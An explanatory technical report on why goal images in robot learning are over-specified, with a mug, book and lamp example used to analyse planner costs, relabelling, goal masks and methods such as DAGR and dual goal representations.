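# Over-specified goal images in robot learning

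## How a picture becomes a robot's goal

A goal image is a picture of a desired final scene that a person gives a robot as its task, instead of a written command or a set of coordinates. The robot's software compares the picture with the current camera view and chooses movements that should make the two more alike. The method is common in research on robot arms that learn from data, mostly for tabletop work such as pushing, stacking and putting one object inside another. Its weakness is that a camera records everything in front of it, including things irrelevant to the task.

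For example, a person might want a robot to put a mug on a coaster, on a desk that also holds a book and a lamp. To make the goal image, she moves the mug there by hand. Her sleeve shifts the book a few centimetres as she does so, and the lamp happens to be on. She photographs the desk and puts the mug back. Before giving the photograph to the robot, she straightens the book and switches off the lamp, which the robot's arm cannot reach. The photograph shows the mug on the coaster, which she wants, but also the shifted book and the lit lamp, which she never thought about.

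This can easily happen in a laboratory. In *Visual Prompt Guided Unified Pushing Policy*, Bui, Gao and colleagues (2026) made goal images for a pushing robot in much the same way, by having a human operator perform the task and using an image of the result as the goal. They point out that the operator can easily disturb neighbouring objects by accident on a crowded table.

### From picture to movement

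A goal-conditioned policy $\pi(a \mid o, g)$ is a learned controller that takes the current observation $o$ and a goal $g$ and outputs an action $a$. In the desk example, $o$ is the latest camera image, usually with the arm's joint angles; $g$ is the photograph; and $a$ is a small movement of the gripper. After the arm moves, the camera takes a new image and the policy computes the next action. A person can give the same policy a different task by changing $g$.

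Training such a policy takes many examples of goals together with behaviour that reached them. Hindsight relabelling produces these from existing recordings. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) explain it with a hockey player whose shot passes to the right of the net. The same movement would have scored if the net had stood further right. Likewise, if a robot sets a mug down ten centimetres short of a coaster, the recording still demonstrates how to get the mug to where it ended up. Relabelling is valid because the goal affects which actions the robot picks, but not how the mug moves in response.

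Without relabelling, a robot that learns by trial and error and is rewarded only for success may never receive a reward. Andrychowicz and colleagues illustrate this with a learner that must turn a row of bits into a random target pattern by flipping one bit per step. With 40 bits there are about a trillion patterns, so the learner will almost never reach the target by chance. Relabelling treats a pattern the learner did reach as the goal, so every failed run still gives it an example of success.

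Relabelling needs a rule, $m(s)$, that turns a state $s$ into a goal which that state satisfies. In the 2017 experiments, $m(s)$ was only the position of a box or a puck. When the goal is a camera frame, $m(s)$ is the whole frame, so the goal includes everything visible in it.

Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, define a reward that shows how strict this can be:

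$$r_g(s_t, a_t) = (1-\gamma)\, p(s_{t+1} = s_g \mid s_t, a_t).$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at time $t$, $s_g$ is the goal state, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Apart from the constant, the reward is the probability (strictly, the probability density) that the next state is exactly the goal state. This definition has the advantage that nobody has to invent a distance measure by hand, but it gives no part of $s_g$ special status, so a desk with the mug on the coaster and the book straight counts as a different state from the one in the photograph.

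A planner reaches its actions by another route. It relies on a world model, a learned model that predicts how the scene changes after an action, and it searches for actions whose predicted result is nearest the goal. *Visual Foresight* (2018) describes an influential early system of this type. In the common version, according to Hu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Know Thyself*, the planner scores a predicted image by its squared difference from the goal image, pixel by pixel. Many newer planners compare embeddings instead, an embedding being the list of numbers into which a neural network turns an image. The planner in *V-JEPA 2* (2025) works like this:

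1. The network turns the goal image and the current camera image into embeddings.
2. The planner draws many random action sequences, and the world model predicts the embedding that each would lead to.
3. The planner scores each sequence by the distance between the predicted embedding and the goal's, shifts its sampling towards the better ones, and draws again. After several rounds it settles on one sequence.
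4. The robot carries out only the first action. Then the camera takes a new image and the search starts over.

What counts as "distance" decides what the robot does. Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, give a typical formula. Their network cuts each image into a grid of 256 patches and describes each patch with 1,280 numbers. Write $x_{pk}$ for the $k$-th number describing patch $p$ of the predicted scene, and $y_{pk}$ for its counterpart in the goal image. The basic cost of the predicted scene is then

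$$\text{cost} = \frac{1}{256 \times 1280}\,\sum_{p,\,k} (x_{pk} - y_{pk})^2.$$

This is an average over every number in every patch. If the mug covers four of the 256 patches, the other 252 describe the rest of the desk, and each patch has the same weight in the average. Planners of this kind assume that the distance between embeddings reflects how far the scene is from the goal. Liu and Ding (2026) state this assumption in *DOCK* and doubt that it holds for tasks like the one with the mug, where the object fills a few patches beside a much larger background and a robot arm.

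### Why people use pictures anyway

Goal images are attractive mainly because they don't require anyone to label the data. *Goal Representations for Instruction Following* (Myers, He and colleagues, 2023) used about 7,000 robot trajectories with written instructions and 47,000 without. A policy that takes goal images can learn from the unlabeled trajectories immediately, because the last frame of any recording can serve as the goal, while a policy that takes only written instructions can't use them until someone writes the captions. *RoboCat* (Bousmalis, Vezzani and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind project that trained one policy for several kinds of robot arm, also used failed attempts, on the reasoning that a trajectory always succeeds at reaching its own last image.

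Pictures also show exact positions, which words mostly leave open. *RT-Sketch* (Sundaresan, Vuong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking a household robot to put the utensils, a napkin and a plate on the table. The request doesn't specify where the fork goes in relation to the plate, or whether the gap between them matters. A person who cares about these details has to give distances in centimetres or provide a photograph of a laid table, which settles them all.

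Mylonas and Spyropoulos note that a planner's user can also change the goal image without training a new component to judge success at the new task.

The method is still in use. The general-purpose robot model in *π0.7* (2026) uses computer-generated pictures of the near future, because a picture based on the robot's current view can often make the objective clearer than words can. But according to *Goal Images Are Control Targets* (2026), an unfaithful goal image misleads the policy "from the first step".

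Goal images also have practical drawbacks. Myers and colleagues suspect that most users would rather tell a robot what they want than show it. Someone must also have done the job once already to photograph the result. For a job like putting a mug on a coaster, that removes much of the reason to use a robot.

### When a goal is over-specified

A goal is over-specified when it includes requirements the person doesn't care about, so that some outcomes she would accept count as failures. The woman at the desk would be content with the mug anywhere on the coaster, with its handle pointing any way, the book straight or crooked, and the lamp on or off. The endless variety of scenes she would accept is called a goal set, and the photograph shows only one of them. The term "over-specified" was in use by 2024, when Sundaresan and colleagues wrote that language "can be ambiguous and images can be over-specified".

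Over-specification is a mismatch between a picture and what the person wants, so nobody can detect it from the picture alone. If she had wanted the whole desk arranged for a catalogue shoot, the same photograph would have been exactly right, including the crooked book. Information about which parts of the picture matter has to come from elsewhere, whether from the way the robot was trained, an added instruction, or a goal mask that lists those parts.

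Researchers had noticed the difficulty by 2023. Bousmalis and colleagues wrote that learning from visual goals is hard because an image also records much that the robot has no need to reproduce, such as how the scene is lit and where any distractors happen to be. A distractor is an object that has nothing to do with the task, like the book. The two examples are well chosen because a robot can move a distractor but can seldom change the lighting. Bousmalis and colleagues made the remark in their survey of earlier work and supported it with a citation, not a measurement of their own.

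Incidental detail is anything a goal image records that is not part of the task. It is controllable if the robot's actions can change it, and uncontrollable otherwise. Incidental detail comes in four kinds.

Movable distractors are the most obvious example. The book is controllable because the arm can push it, unless someone carries it out of the room after taking the photograph.

The robot's own body is an easily overlooked part of a goal image. A camera that watches an arm at work nearly always has the arm in view, and Hu and colleagues report that goal images for planners usually have to show it in a plausible pose for finishing the task. A robot can change its arm's pose but not its shape or colour, so a photograph showing one model of robot is a poor goal for another. A photograph that the woman took by hand has no arm in it. To deal with the pose, Pinto, Andrychowicz and colleagues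 (2017), in *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning*, used simulated goal images that showed a block in the right place and the arm in a random position, and based the reward on the block alone. This was possible because the simulator provided the block's exact position, which a photograph does not.

The surroundings include the lamp, the daylight, the wall and the surface of the desk. An arm bolted to a table can control almost none of this. Sundaresan and colleagues write that changes in lighting, object appearance and background texture can disrupt a policy that works from goal images.

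The last kind is camera position, where a small change alters nearly every pixel. If someone knocks the tripod after the goal photograph is taken but before the task begins, no movement of the arm will restore the old view. A robot on wheels carries its camera, so it can drive back to the right spot. *Visual Task Progress Estimation with Appearance Invariant Embeddings for Robot Control* (2020) observes that work with fixed arms has mostly not had to treat viewpoint as a main concern.

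### Three harms to look for

The mildest problem is wasted effort. Once the mug is on the coaster, the arm may keep moving to match the pose it had in the photograph. Or the planner may pass over a quick way of moving the mug because a slower one makes the whole scene look more like the photograph. Training can be wasteful too, if a policy uses examples and capacity to learn to reproduce details that nobody will ever ask for.

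An unreachable goal is a different problem. If the lamp is lit in the photograph but the robot cannot turn it on, no sequence of actions makes the desk match, and a robot that stops only when the match is close enough may never stop. This seldom comes up in training with relabelled recordings. *Hyper-GoalNet*, a 2025 paper on goal-image policies, takes its training goals from later frames of the same demonstration, which guarantees that they are physically possible. A photograph from another day may show a scene the robot cannot recreate. The remaining mismatch can be harmless. If the unlit lamp adds the same amount to every plan's mismatch score, the best plan does not change. But the mismatch can affect which plan is best if it varies with the robot's actions, for instance because the arm can lower the score by blocking the camera's view of the lamp.

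The third harm is unrequested rearrangement. The robot puts the mug on the coaster, then pushes the book out of line to match the photograph. This also takes effort, but more seriously, the person returns to find their desk disturbed. That is a nuisance when the object is a book, and it could be much worse if it were a full glass.

How likely any of this is depends on the controller. A planner that averages over all 256 patches compares the whole scene, as its formula shows. A goal-conditioned policy has no such formula to inspect, and its training may or may not have taught it to disregard the book. Bousmalis and colleagues describe their goal image as an example of the solved task, not as a specific state to reach, and they judge the robot only on whether it did the task. Their description explains how they intend the image to work, but it doesn't establish what the trained network does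 with a crooked book.

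## What matching the whole scene demands

All three harms follow from the arithmetic of comparing a scene with a picture. A real image contains many thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show what goes wrong. Let the state $s = (s_1, s_2, s_3)$ hold the mug's position, the book's position and the lamp's brightness, and let $g = (g_1, g_2, g_3)$ hold the same three values as the photograph shows them.

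### Exact goals, goal sets and masks

Andrychowicz and colleagues treat a goal as a yes-or-no test on states. The strictest test is an exact goal, which only the state $g$ itself passes:

$$f_g(s) = [s = g] = [s_1 = g_1]\times[s_2 = g_2]\times[s_3 = g_3].$$

Each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. Because the brackets multiply, one wrong entry makes the product 0, even if the mug is in exactly the right place and only the lamp is wrong. Real systems allow some tolerance, but every entry still has to be close to its goal value.

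An exact goal is a goal set (the states that count as success) with a single member. A goal mask $q$ is a simple way to describe a larger set. It holds a 1 for each entry that counts and a 0 for each entry to ignore. Together with the photograph it defines

$$\mathcal{G}(g,q) = \{\, s : s_i = g_i \text{ for every } i \text{ with } q_i = 1 \,\},$$

a notation adapted from Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2026), in *Goal Sets, Not Goal States*. For the woman at the desk, $q = (1, 0, 0)$. The set then contains every desk with the mug in place, whatever the book and the lamp are doing.

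A mask of this kind cannot represent some goal sets. *Visual Foresight* mentions the task of putting a cup in front of a plate, wherever the plate is. Neither object has a required position, so no choice of ones and zeros specifies the right states.

A yes-or-no test also gives a planner no guidance until some plan passes it. Planners therefore usually work with a graded score, such as the weighted cost

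$$C(s,g) = \sum_i w_i\,(s_i - g_i)^2.$$

The weight $w_i$ sets how much a mismatch in entry $i$ matters, so masking the book amounts to setting its weight to zero. *DisCo RL* (Nasiriany, Pong and colleagues, 2021) uses a more general form of this cost function, with extra terms that can express relations like the one between the cup and the plate.

### Why the planner moves the book

Suppose the desk starts out like this:

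| | Mismatch with the photograph | Weight | Contribution to the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 20 cm | 1 | 1 × 20² = 400 |
| Book | 10 cm | 6 | 6 × 10² = 600 |
| Lamp | 5 units too dim | 40 | 40 × 5² = 1,000 |

The starting cost is 2,000. The numbers are made up, but it is realistic for the book to outweigh the mug. Hu and colleagues point out that a pixel-by-pixel cost gives large objects more weight than small ones. The lamp has the largest weight because its light reaches much of the desk. Such weights depend on how much of the picture each thing affects, not on anyone's choice.

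Suppose the planner can make one push, which can put either object exactly where the photograph shows it. Moving the mug lowers the cost from 2,000 to 1,600, while moving the book lowers it to 1,400. The planner therefore pushes a straight book out of line and leaves the mug where it was. Its search has worked correctly, since 1,400 is the lowest cost that one push can reach.

With these distances, the planner moves the book first whenever the book's weight is above 4. With a weight of 6, it moves the book first if the book is more than about 8.2 cm from its place in the photograph. Small displacements add little because the distances are squared. If the woman's sleeve had shifted the book by only 3 cm, the book would contribute 54 and the planner would start with the mug.

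Given a second push, the planner moves the other object as well, and the cost falls to 1,000. The mug is now on the coaster, as the woman wanted, but the book is crooked and the robot has used two pushes for a job that needed one. Both the wasted push and the unrequested rearrangement happen here because something the robot can move has a positive weight.

With the book and the lamp masked out, the starting cost is 400. Pushing the mug brings it to 0 and pushing the book leaves it at 400, so the planner pushes the mug. But the mask also means that knocking the book to the floor doesn't raise the cost, unless the robot's designers add a separate penalty for disturbing objects.

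Citing the experience with *Visual Foresight*, Hu and colleagues write that the robot's arm frequently dominates the pixel cost, so the planner often matches the arm's position in the goal image and ignores the objects it should move. *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning* (2018) illustrates this with planned trajectories. When the planner used pixel distance, it mostly tried to match the arm in an example image of success. When it used distance between learned features, it did the same and ignored the task entirely. These trajectories are individual examples, so they show that the failure happens but not how often.

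### What the lamp does

The lamp adds 1,000 to the cost of every plan, so it doesn't affect which one the planner chooses. Without the lamp, the two single pushes would leave 600 and 400 instead of 1,600 and 1,400, and the planner would still choose the book.

Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version of this. Suppose part of the state changes independently of what the robot does, and the reward is the sum of two terms, one of which depends only on that part. The robot's behaviour then affects only the other term's contribution to the expected total reward, so any behaviour that maximises that contribution is best overall. A robot with a graded cost can thus act sensibly towards a goal it cannot fully reach. Warde-Farley, Van de Wiele and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised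 Control through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards*, report that when a goal includes distractors outside the system's control, a policy trained with a learned measure of similarity tends to match the controllable parts as closely as it can.

The trouble starts when the robot has to decide whether it has finished. Suppose it counts the task as done when the cost is 50 or less. After both pushes the cost is still 1,000, so the robot never registers success, although the mug is exactly where the woman wants it. The theorem doesn't apply here because a pass-or-fail test is not a sum. Like the exact goal, the test requires every part of the scene to be nearly right at once.

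This is most damaging for a robot that learns by trial and error from success alone. In the basic scheme that Andrychowicz and colleagues describe, the robot receives a reward of −1 at every step until it passes the test. If the lamp makes passing impossible, a 50-step trial scores −50 whether the robot puts the mug on the coaster or throws it on the floor, so the reward doesn't teach the robot to prefer either outcome. In the bit-flipping puzzle, one stuck bit puts half of all random target patterns out of reach, and with ten stuck bits only one target in 1,024 is reachable.

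Controllable details also slow this kind of learning by making success rarer. A random row of 13 bits matches a full target once in 8,192 tries on average, compared with once in eight if only three of the bits counted. In the experiments, a learner without hindsight relabelling solved the puzzle with up to 13 bits, while one with relabelling solved it with up to 50. Relabelling also avoids the problem with the lamp during training, but not when a person supplies a photograph as the goal.

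A related problem is that a planner already at work has no signal to stop. After both pushes, it takes a new image, computes a cost of 1,000 and searches again. With perfect predictions, it would find nothing better than keeping still, and it would wait without ever reporting that the job was done. But real predictions contain small errors. If the world model wrongly predicts that a nudge will lower the cost to 998, the planner carries out the nudge, and later errors can cause more nudges.

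Raising the threshold to 1,050 would let the robot finish with the lamp off. But if someone switches the lamp on before the robot starts, the initial cost is only 400 + 600 = 1,000, and the robot reports success before it has touched anything. A more sensible rule is to stop when no plan would reduce the cost by a worthwhile amount. This rule can handle a constant cost like the lamp's, but the robot will also have moved the book by the time it stops.

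Daylight causes a learner more trouble than a lamp that stays off, because it changes from one trial to the next. Suppose the light matches the photograph on a bright day and is 5 units too dim on a dull one. A trial that leaves both objects alone on a bright day ends with a cost of 1,000, while one that correctly moves the mug on a dull day ends with a cost of 1,600. The learner has to average over many trials to detect the benefit of moving the mug. Dietterich and colleagues bound the number of trials needed to estimate how good a behaviour is, and their bound grows in proportion to the variance of the total reward. Removing the part of the reward that the learner can't control lowers that variance, unless that part tends to offset the rest. A planner avoids most of this problem because it compares its plans under the same light.

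### When lighting and position mix

So far the lamp has had its own entry in the list, which the mug could not affect. But in an embedding, the same number may depend on both the position of the mug and the brightness of the room.

Suppose the embedding of a scene is the sum of one part that depends on the objects and another that depends on the light. Write $\Delta u$ for the difference that the objects make between the current scene and the goal, and $\Delta v$ for the difference that the light makes. The squared distance between the two embeddings is

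$$\lVert \Delta u + \Delta v \rVert^2 = \lVert \Delta u \rVert^2 + 2\,\Delta u \cdot \Delta v + \lVert \Delta v \rVert^2.$$

The last term is the same constant as before. The middle term depends on both the light and where the robot puts the objects, so it can change which plan ranks best. It disappears if the light and the objects affect separate numbers in the embedding, as they did in the table.

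A one-number embedding shows how bad this can be. Suppose the number is the mug's distance from the coaster in centimetres, minus 2 for every unit by which the lamp is too dim. The photograph gives 0. With the lamp 5 units too dim, a mug at distance $x$ gives $x - 10$, and the cost is $(x - 10)^2$. The cost is 100 at the start, when the mug is 20 cm away, and 100 again when the mug is on the coaster, but it is 0 halfway there. The planner would therefore leave the mug 10 cm short of the coaster and, with a threshold of 50, report success.

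A real embedding has far more numbers, and those that depend only on the mug move the best position closer to the coaster. Adding just one such number, equal to $x$, reduces the distance from 10 cm to 5 cm, but the light still affects where the mug ends up.

*Learning Domain Invariant Representations in Goal-conditioned Block MDPs* (Han, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) states a condition that rules this out. The paper treats each image as the product of a task state and an environmental factor, such as lighting or background, which changes independently of the robot's actions. An encoder (the network that produces the embedding) has "perfect alignment" if it gives two images the same embedding exactly when they show the same task state. With such an encoder, the lamp no longer affects the cost, and the false finish halfway to the coaster disappears. The condition is strict, and there is no particular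 reason to expect an encoder trained on general images to satisfy it.

### From the book and the lamp to other details

Any movable distractor is like the book. The robot spends effort on it and may move it somewhere nobody wanted it. A distractor that someone has since removed is more like the lamp.

The robot controls its arm's pose, so matching the pose in the photograph also competes with the task. This is often harmless if the robot can finish the job and then adopt the pose, which requires only some extra movement. It becomes serious when the arm's weight in the objective is so large that the robot matches the pose first and the planner never plans far enough ahead to account for the benefit of moving the mug. If the photograph shows a different model of robot, the mismatch varies with the arm's position, unlike the constant mismatch from the lamp, and the planner may reduce it by keeping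 the arm out of view.

Differences in lighting and background prevent a full match with the goal image, but they don't change where the robot puts objects as long as the comparison keeps them separate from those objects. A shift in the camera, which the robot can't control either, is seldom separate from the objects' positions, so it can also cause the robot to misplace them. If everything on the desk now appears 3 cm further left than in the photograph, a planner that matches positions in the image will put the mug 3 cm too far to the right.

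### What the argument takes for granted

The worked example gives each object a weight and measures its error in centimetres, but pixel error doesn't reliably track distance. Once the mug no longer overlaps its place in the photograph, moving it another 10 cm away may leave the pixel error unchanged. *Self-supervised Visual Reinforcement Learning with Object-centric Representations* (2020) warns that when raw camera images serve as goals, the reward corresponds little to distances in the world. The actual weights are also unknown. If the encoder barely registers books, the book's weight is near zero, and the planner leaves it alone even without a mask.

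The example also assumes a planner that finds the best plan. A real planner tries a limited number of action sequences, looks a limited distance ahead and relies on imperfect predictions. It may miss the book because it never samples the right push, or fail at the mug for reasons unrelated to the book. Mylonas and Spyropoulos tested a planner that moved a simulated ball to a goal, either in the same room or through a doorway in the next one. With the ordinary embedding distance, it succeeded in 21 of 25 same-room cases but only 6 of 25 doorway cases. After they trained a small network to correct the distance, leaving the encoder, world model and search settings unchanged, it succeeded in 24 of the doorway cases. The scene contained no distractors. The ordinary distance failed because it could rate a position just across the wall from the goal as close to the goal. A planner's failure with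 a goal image is therefore not enough to show that the image was over-specified.

### Policies that learn by imitation

Many robots that take goal images have no cost to minimise when they act. A policy trained by imitation learns to reproduce the actions in recorded demonstrations, by adjusting its network to increase

$$\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid o_t, g),$$

where the goal $g$ is usually a later frame of the same recording. Nothing in this sum measures how far the scene is from the goal. Once trained, the policy simply turns the two images into an action. It has no total for the lamp to inflate and no threshold to miss, so the argument about the unreachable goal does not carry over as it stands.

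A policy trained on demonstrations can behave much like the planner and push the book, although it computes no cost. In a recording, the book's position differs between the current frame and the last one only if something moves it, and that is usually the demonstrator. A policy that has learned this pattern well will tend to push the book when the goal image shows it in a different place. How strong this tendency is depends on the demonstrations. If nobody in them ever moved a book, the policy has had no chance to learn the connection.

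The lamp causes a different problem. If the lighting stays the same throughout each recording, the current image and the goal image always have the same lighting during training. A goal photograph with different lighting then gives the network a combination that was absent from its training data, and its training does not determine what it will do.

In *DynaGuide*, Du and Song (2025) trained a goal-image policy by imitation in a simulated desk scene with a drawer, switches and coloured cubes, using the last frame of each recording as the goal. The policy performed almost perfectly on the fixed parts of the desk when the goal images came from successful runs. They then made new goal images that showed the target part, such as the drawer, in the desired position, with everything else, including the robot's arm, placed at random. With these images, the policy's average success rate fell below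 10%. Du and Song call these goals "underspecified" because the arm's pose no longer hints at the task, but they are over-specified in this report's sense because each also shows an arbitrary arrangement of everything else that nobody wants.

Du and Song attribute the collapse to inputs unlike those in training, but the low success rate alone can't rule out that the policy was instead moving the wrong objects. They also tested a method that, unlike the goal-image policy, uses embedding distance. It steers a policy trained without goals, and it succeeded 5.4 times as often. So explicit distance to a goal image can be more robust, even though it causes the planner's errors. But the comparison favoured the steering method in one respect, because it could combine many goal images, whose random details partly cancelled out, while the goal-image policy received only one.

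Bui and colleagues suspect something similar in their pushing robot, also trained by imitation. They hypothesize that the policy attends too closely to the goal image, so neighbouring objects that were shifted by accident distract it from the main task. Vélez García and colleagues found that an imitation learner in simulation did better on all five of their object-moving tasks when its goals contained only the entries relevant to the task. They changed the goals during training as well, so the improvement reflects what the policy learned as well as the goals it was given at test time.

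The choice of training goals can also teach a policy to rely on the background. *Attacca* (2026) studies game tasks such as mining a diamond and hunting a cow. It explains that a goal image from the same game world as the recorded run shows the same terrain, so a policy can do well by matching the terrain without looking for the cow. *Attacca* instead pairs each run with a picture of the same kind of target in a different world. With goal images on four different backgrounds, the resulting agent succeeded in 68% to 96% of attempts, against 8% to 28% for an earlier agent, ROCKET-2. This compares two complete agents, so the change in goal images may account for only part of the gap.

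## Which details a robot can learn to ignore without being told

A goal mask would stop the robot from pushing the book, but someone has to write it. It would be more convenient if the robot could learn from its own recordings which parts of a photograph to ignore. Researchers have tried two cues. The first is whether part of the scene already matches the photograph, since it then needs no work. The second is whether the robot's actions can change that part, since the robot gains nothing by pursuing what it cannot change. Each cue removes some incidental detail, but neither rules out a book that has moved since the photograph was taken, because the book no longer matches and the robot can move it.

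### Ignoring what already matches

A world model has limited capacity, and standard training spreads it over the whole image. *Goal-Aware Prediction* (Nair, Savarese and Finn, 2020) gives the example of a robot picking up a pen from a cluttered desk. Standard training pushes the model to predict every object on the desk equally well, although only the pen and the objects next to it matter.

They begin by working out which prediction errors a planner can afford. Suppose the planner compares several action sequences and picks the one with the lowest predicted cost. Write $c_1$ for the true cost of the best sequence, $c_i$ for the true cost of another, and $\hat c_1$ and $\hat c_i$ for the predictions. The planner's choice is certain to be within $\varepsilon$ of the best if

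$$|c_1-\hat c_1| < \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad |c_i-\hat c_i| < (c_i-c_1)-\varepsilon \ \text{ whenever } c_i > c_1+\varepsilon.$$

The worse a plan is, the less accurate the prediction for it needs to be. If the best plan has a cost of 100 and $\varepsilon$ is 50, the predicted cost of that plan must be within 50 of its true cost, but the prediction for a plan with a cost of 1,000 can be wrong by almost 850. Nair and colleagues checked this in a simple navigation task by adding noise to the predictions for a tenth of the candidate plans at a time. Noise on the better plans cut the success rate sharply, while noise on the worst plans hardly affected it.

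Their method tries to shift the model's errors towards the bad plans. The network receives the current image $s_t$ and the goal image $s_g$ together. Instead of predicting the next image, it learns to predict how much of the goal will still be missing after the next action:

$$s_g - s_{t+1}.$$

Hindsight relabelling sets the last frame of each 30-step training clip as the goal for that clip. Wherever the scene already matches the goal image, the difference between them is zero and the network has nothing to model. The difference also shrinks as the robot approaches the goal, so good plans become the easiest to predict.

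Nair and colleagues trained the model on 2,000 recordings of a simulated arm moving at random near three blocks and a door. They compared its predictions for 1,000 random action sequences with what happened in the simulator. Over all 1,000, it was no more accurate than the other models (its average error was the highest according to the paper's text, but similar to the others according to a figure caption). On the ten sequences that ended nearest the goal, its error was by far the lowest. In one poor sequence, the arm hit blocks irrelevant to the task, and the model did not predict their movement at all.

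More accurate predictions on good plans led to better planning. The tasks were to push one block, push two blocks, close the door and open the door, with distractors on the table during the door tasks. Over 200 trials of each task, the method succeeded 10 to 20 percentage points more often than the alternatives on three of the four. On recordings of real robots, a video model that used the method also made smaller errors on sequences that reached the goal. But a version that received the goal image and predicted ordinary frames did equally well, so the benefit on real images seems to come from showing the network the goal rather than from predicting the difference.

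For an over-specified photograph, the trouble is in what the subtraction leaves behind. On the desk from the previous section, where the mug is 20 cm from its place in the photograph, the book 10 cm and the lamp 5 units too dim,

$$g - s = (20,\ 10,\ 5).$$

All three entries that mislead the planner remain after the subtraction. It removes details such as the wall and the desktop, which saves modelling effort, but these already matched the photograph and so added nothing to the planner's cost. The book still counts as part of the task because it has moved since the woman took the picture. Nair and colleagues recognise a version of this problem. They expect their model to waste effort on changing light and moving distractors, and they suggest that a person would have to indicate which kinds of variation matter.

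Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DAGR*, apply the same cue to goal-conditioned policies. Many of these policies encode the goal separately from the current scene, so the goal's embedding is the same whether the robot has just started or has nearly finished. DAGR adjusts that embedding to suit the current scene. It divides the encoded scene and the encoded goal into matching chunks, $s^{(t)}$ and $g^{(t)}$, and gives each pair a mismatch score. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the score is

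$$\Delta_t = \frac{\lVert s^{(t)}-g^{(t)}\rVert}{\max_{t'}\lVert s^{(t')}-g^{(t')}\rVert}.$$

The scores feed into attention, which takes a weighted average of the chunks. A robot needs to act on the chunks that differ from the goal, but ordinary attention gives most weight to those that resemble it. DAGR therefore adds $\zeta\Delta_t$ to the score that sets each chunk's weight, where $\zeta$ is a learned, non-negative coefficient.

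Because the formula divides by the largest mismatch, the worst-matching chunk always scores about 1, however small its mismatch is. If each chunk stood for one object, the mug would have the top score at first, and the book or the lamp would have it once the mug was on the coaster. DAGR's chunks do not correspond to objects, so this example is idealised, but it illustrates that the score does not show when the part of the goal that matters is complete.

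Lei and colleagues also prove that task-irrelevant content in the goal image has no effect on DAGR's output, assuming the encoders feeding DAGR already discard that content. The proof shows that DAGR doesn't reintroduce details such as the lamp, but the encoders have to remove them first.

They tested DAGR on OGBench, a collection of simulated tasks in which policies learn from fixed recordings, by adding it to an existing goal encoder. The results on the image-based tasks were uneven:

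| Image-based task | Existing encoder | With DAGR |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, medium maze | 78% | 90% |
| Four-legged robot, large maze | 40% | 52% |
| Arm moving one cube | 58% | 44% |
| Arm moving two cubes | 9% | 11% |
| Arm rearranging several objects | 26% | 27% |
| Two button puzzles | 0% | 0% |

On the single cube, a simpler attention module without the difference term reached 80%. It also lacked some of DAGR's other parts, so the gap may not be due to the difference term. Further tests on versions of the tasks without images suggest that the term has little effect anywhere. On the large maze, removing it left the success rate unchanged at 85%. The term's learned strength, $\zeta$, ended training at or barely above its negligible starting value in four of the six tasks for which Lei and colleagues report it. They say that the mechanism DAGR is named for does not produce its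 gains in the mazes.

### Ignoring what the robot cannot change

Warde-Farley and colleagues introduced DISCERN, an early method based on control, in 2018. It trains a policy to reach a goal image, together with a second network that looks at the final scene and tries to pick the goal image out of a set of decoys. The policy earns more reward the easier it makes this choice. If the policy has moved the mug to match the goal, the mug's position helps the second network choose, but the lamp's final brightness doesn't, because it is unrelated to which goal the policy was pursuing. The learned measure of similarity therefore comes to reflect things the policy controls, which fits the tendency described earlier to match the controllable parts of a goal and leave the rest. However, what counts as controllable depends on the policy's current skill. Until the policy learns to move mugs, the mug's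 position doesn't help identify the goal either.

Park, Mann and Levine (2025), in *Dual Goal Representations*, define the idea in terms of what is possible, not what one policy has learned so far. They use the temporal distance $d^*(s,g)$. When actions have predictable results, this is the smallest number of steps that can take the robot from state $s$ to goal $g$. They then describe a goal by a list of its distances from every state. The entry for state $s_i$ is

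$$\varphi_i(g) = d^*(s_i,g).$$

Suppose one push can move either the mug or the book to wherever it should go, and success doesn't depend on the lamp. With the mug on the coaster in every photograph, the distances in pushes are:

| Starting desk | Photograph: book straight | Photograph: book crooked, lamp on | Photograph: book crooked, lamp off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug off coaster, book straight | 1 | 2 | 2 |
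| Mug on coaster, book straight | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Mug off coaster, book crooked | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Mug on coaster, book crooked | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each column describes one photograph. The last two are identical, so the lamp cannot mislead a robot that uses them. The column for the straight book is different, although the woman would be equally happy with any of the three outcomes.

Park and colleagues prove two things about such descriptions. The first is that a description keeps everything a policy needs. They define the distance so that $V^*(s,g)=\gamma^{d^*(s,g)}$, where $V^*(s,g)$ is the highest expected reward for reaching $g$ from $s$, discounted for delay. Since the list contains the distance from every state, it also gives the value of every state $s'$ that an action might lead to. A policy can then choose

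$$\arg\max_a\ \mathbb{E}_{s'}\!\left[\gamma^{d^*(s',g)}\right],$$

which is the best possible action. The proof assumes that the policy can identify its current state and knows where each action is likely to lead.

The other result is that two images of the same underlying state have the same description. This requires that each image belongs to only one underlying state, and that the robot succeeds by reaching the goal's underlying state, whatever the image looks like. Swapping one image for the other then leaves every reward unchanged, so all values and distances stay the same too.

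This proof depends mostly on the condition on success. The lamp drops out of the description because it is not part of the definition of success. If success required an exact match with the photograph, a broken lamp would make every distance infinite. The description still includes the book and the arm. Park and colleagues explain that when a robot works from camera images, the underlying state corresponds to the true poses of the arm and the objects.

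The full list of distances is too long to compute for a real robot. Instead, the practical method trains a network to estimate the value of each state-goal pair as the inner product of two embeddings, $\psi(s)^\top\varphi(g)$, and uses $\varphi(g)$, normally 256 numbers, as the goal's description. The training reward depends on whether the recorded state equals the goal, and no separate signal marks two differently lit images as the same. If the network learns to ignore lighting, that has to come from how it generalises.

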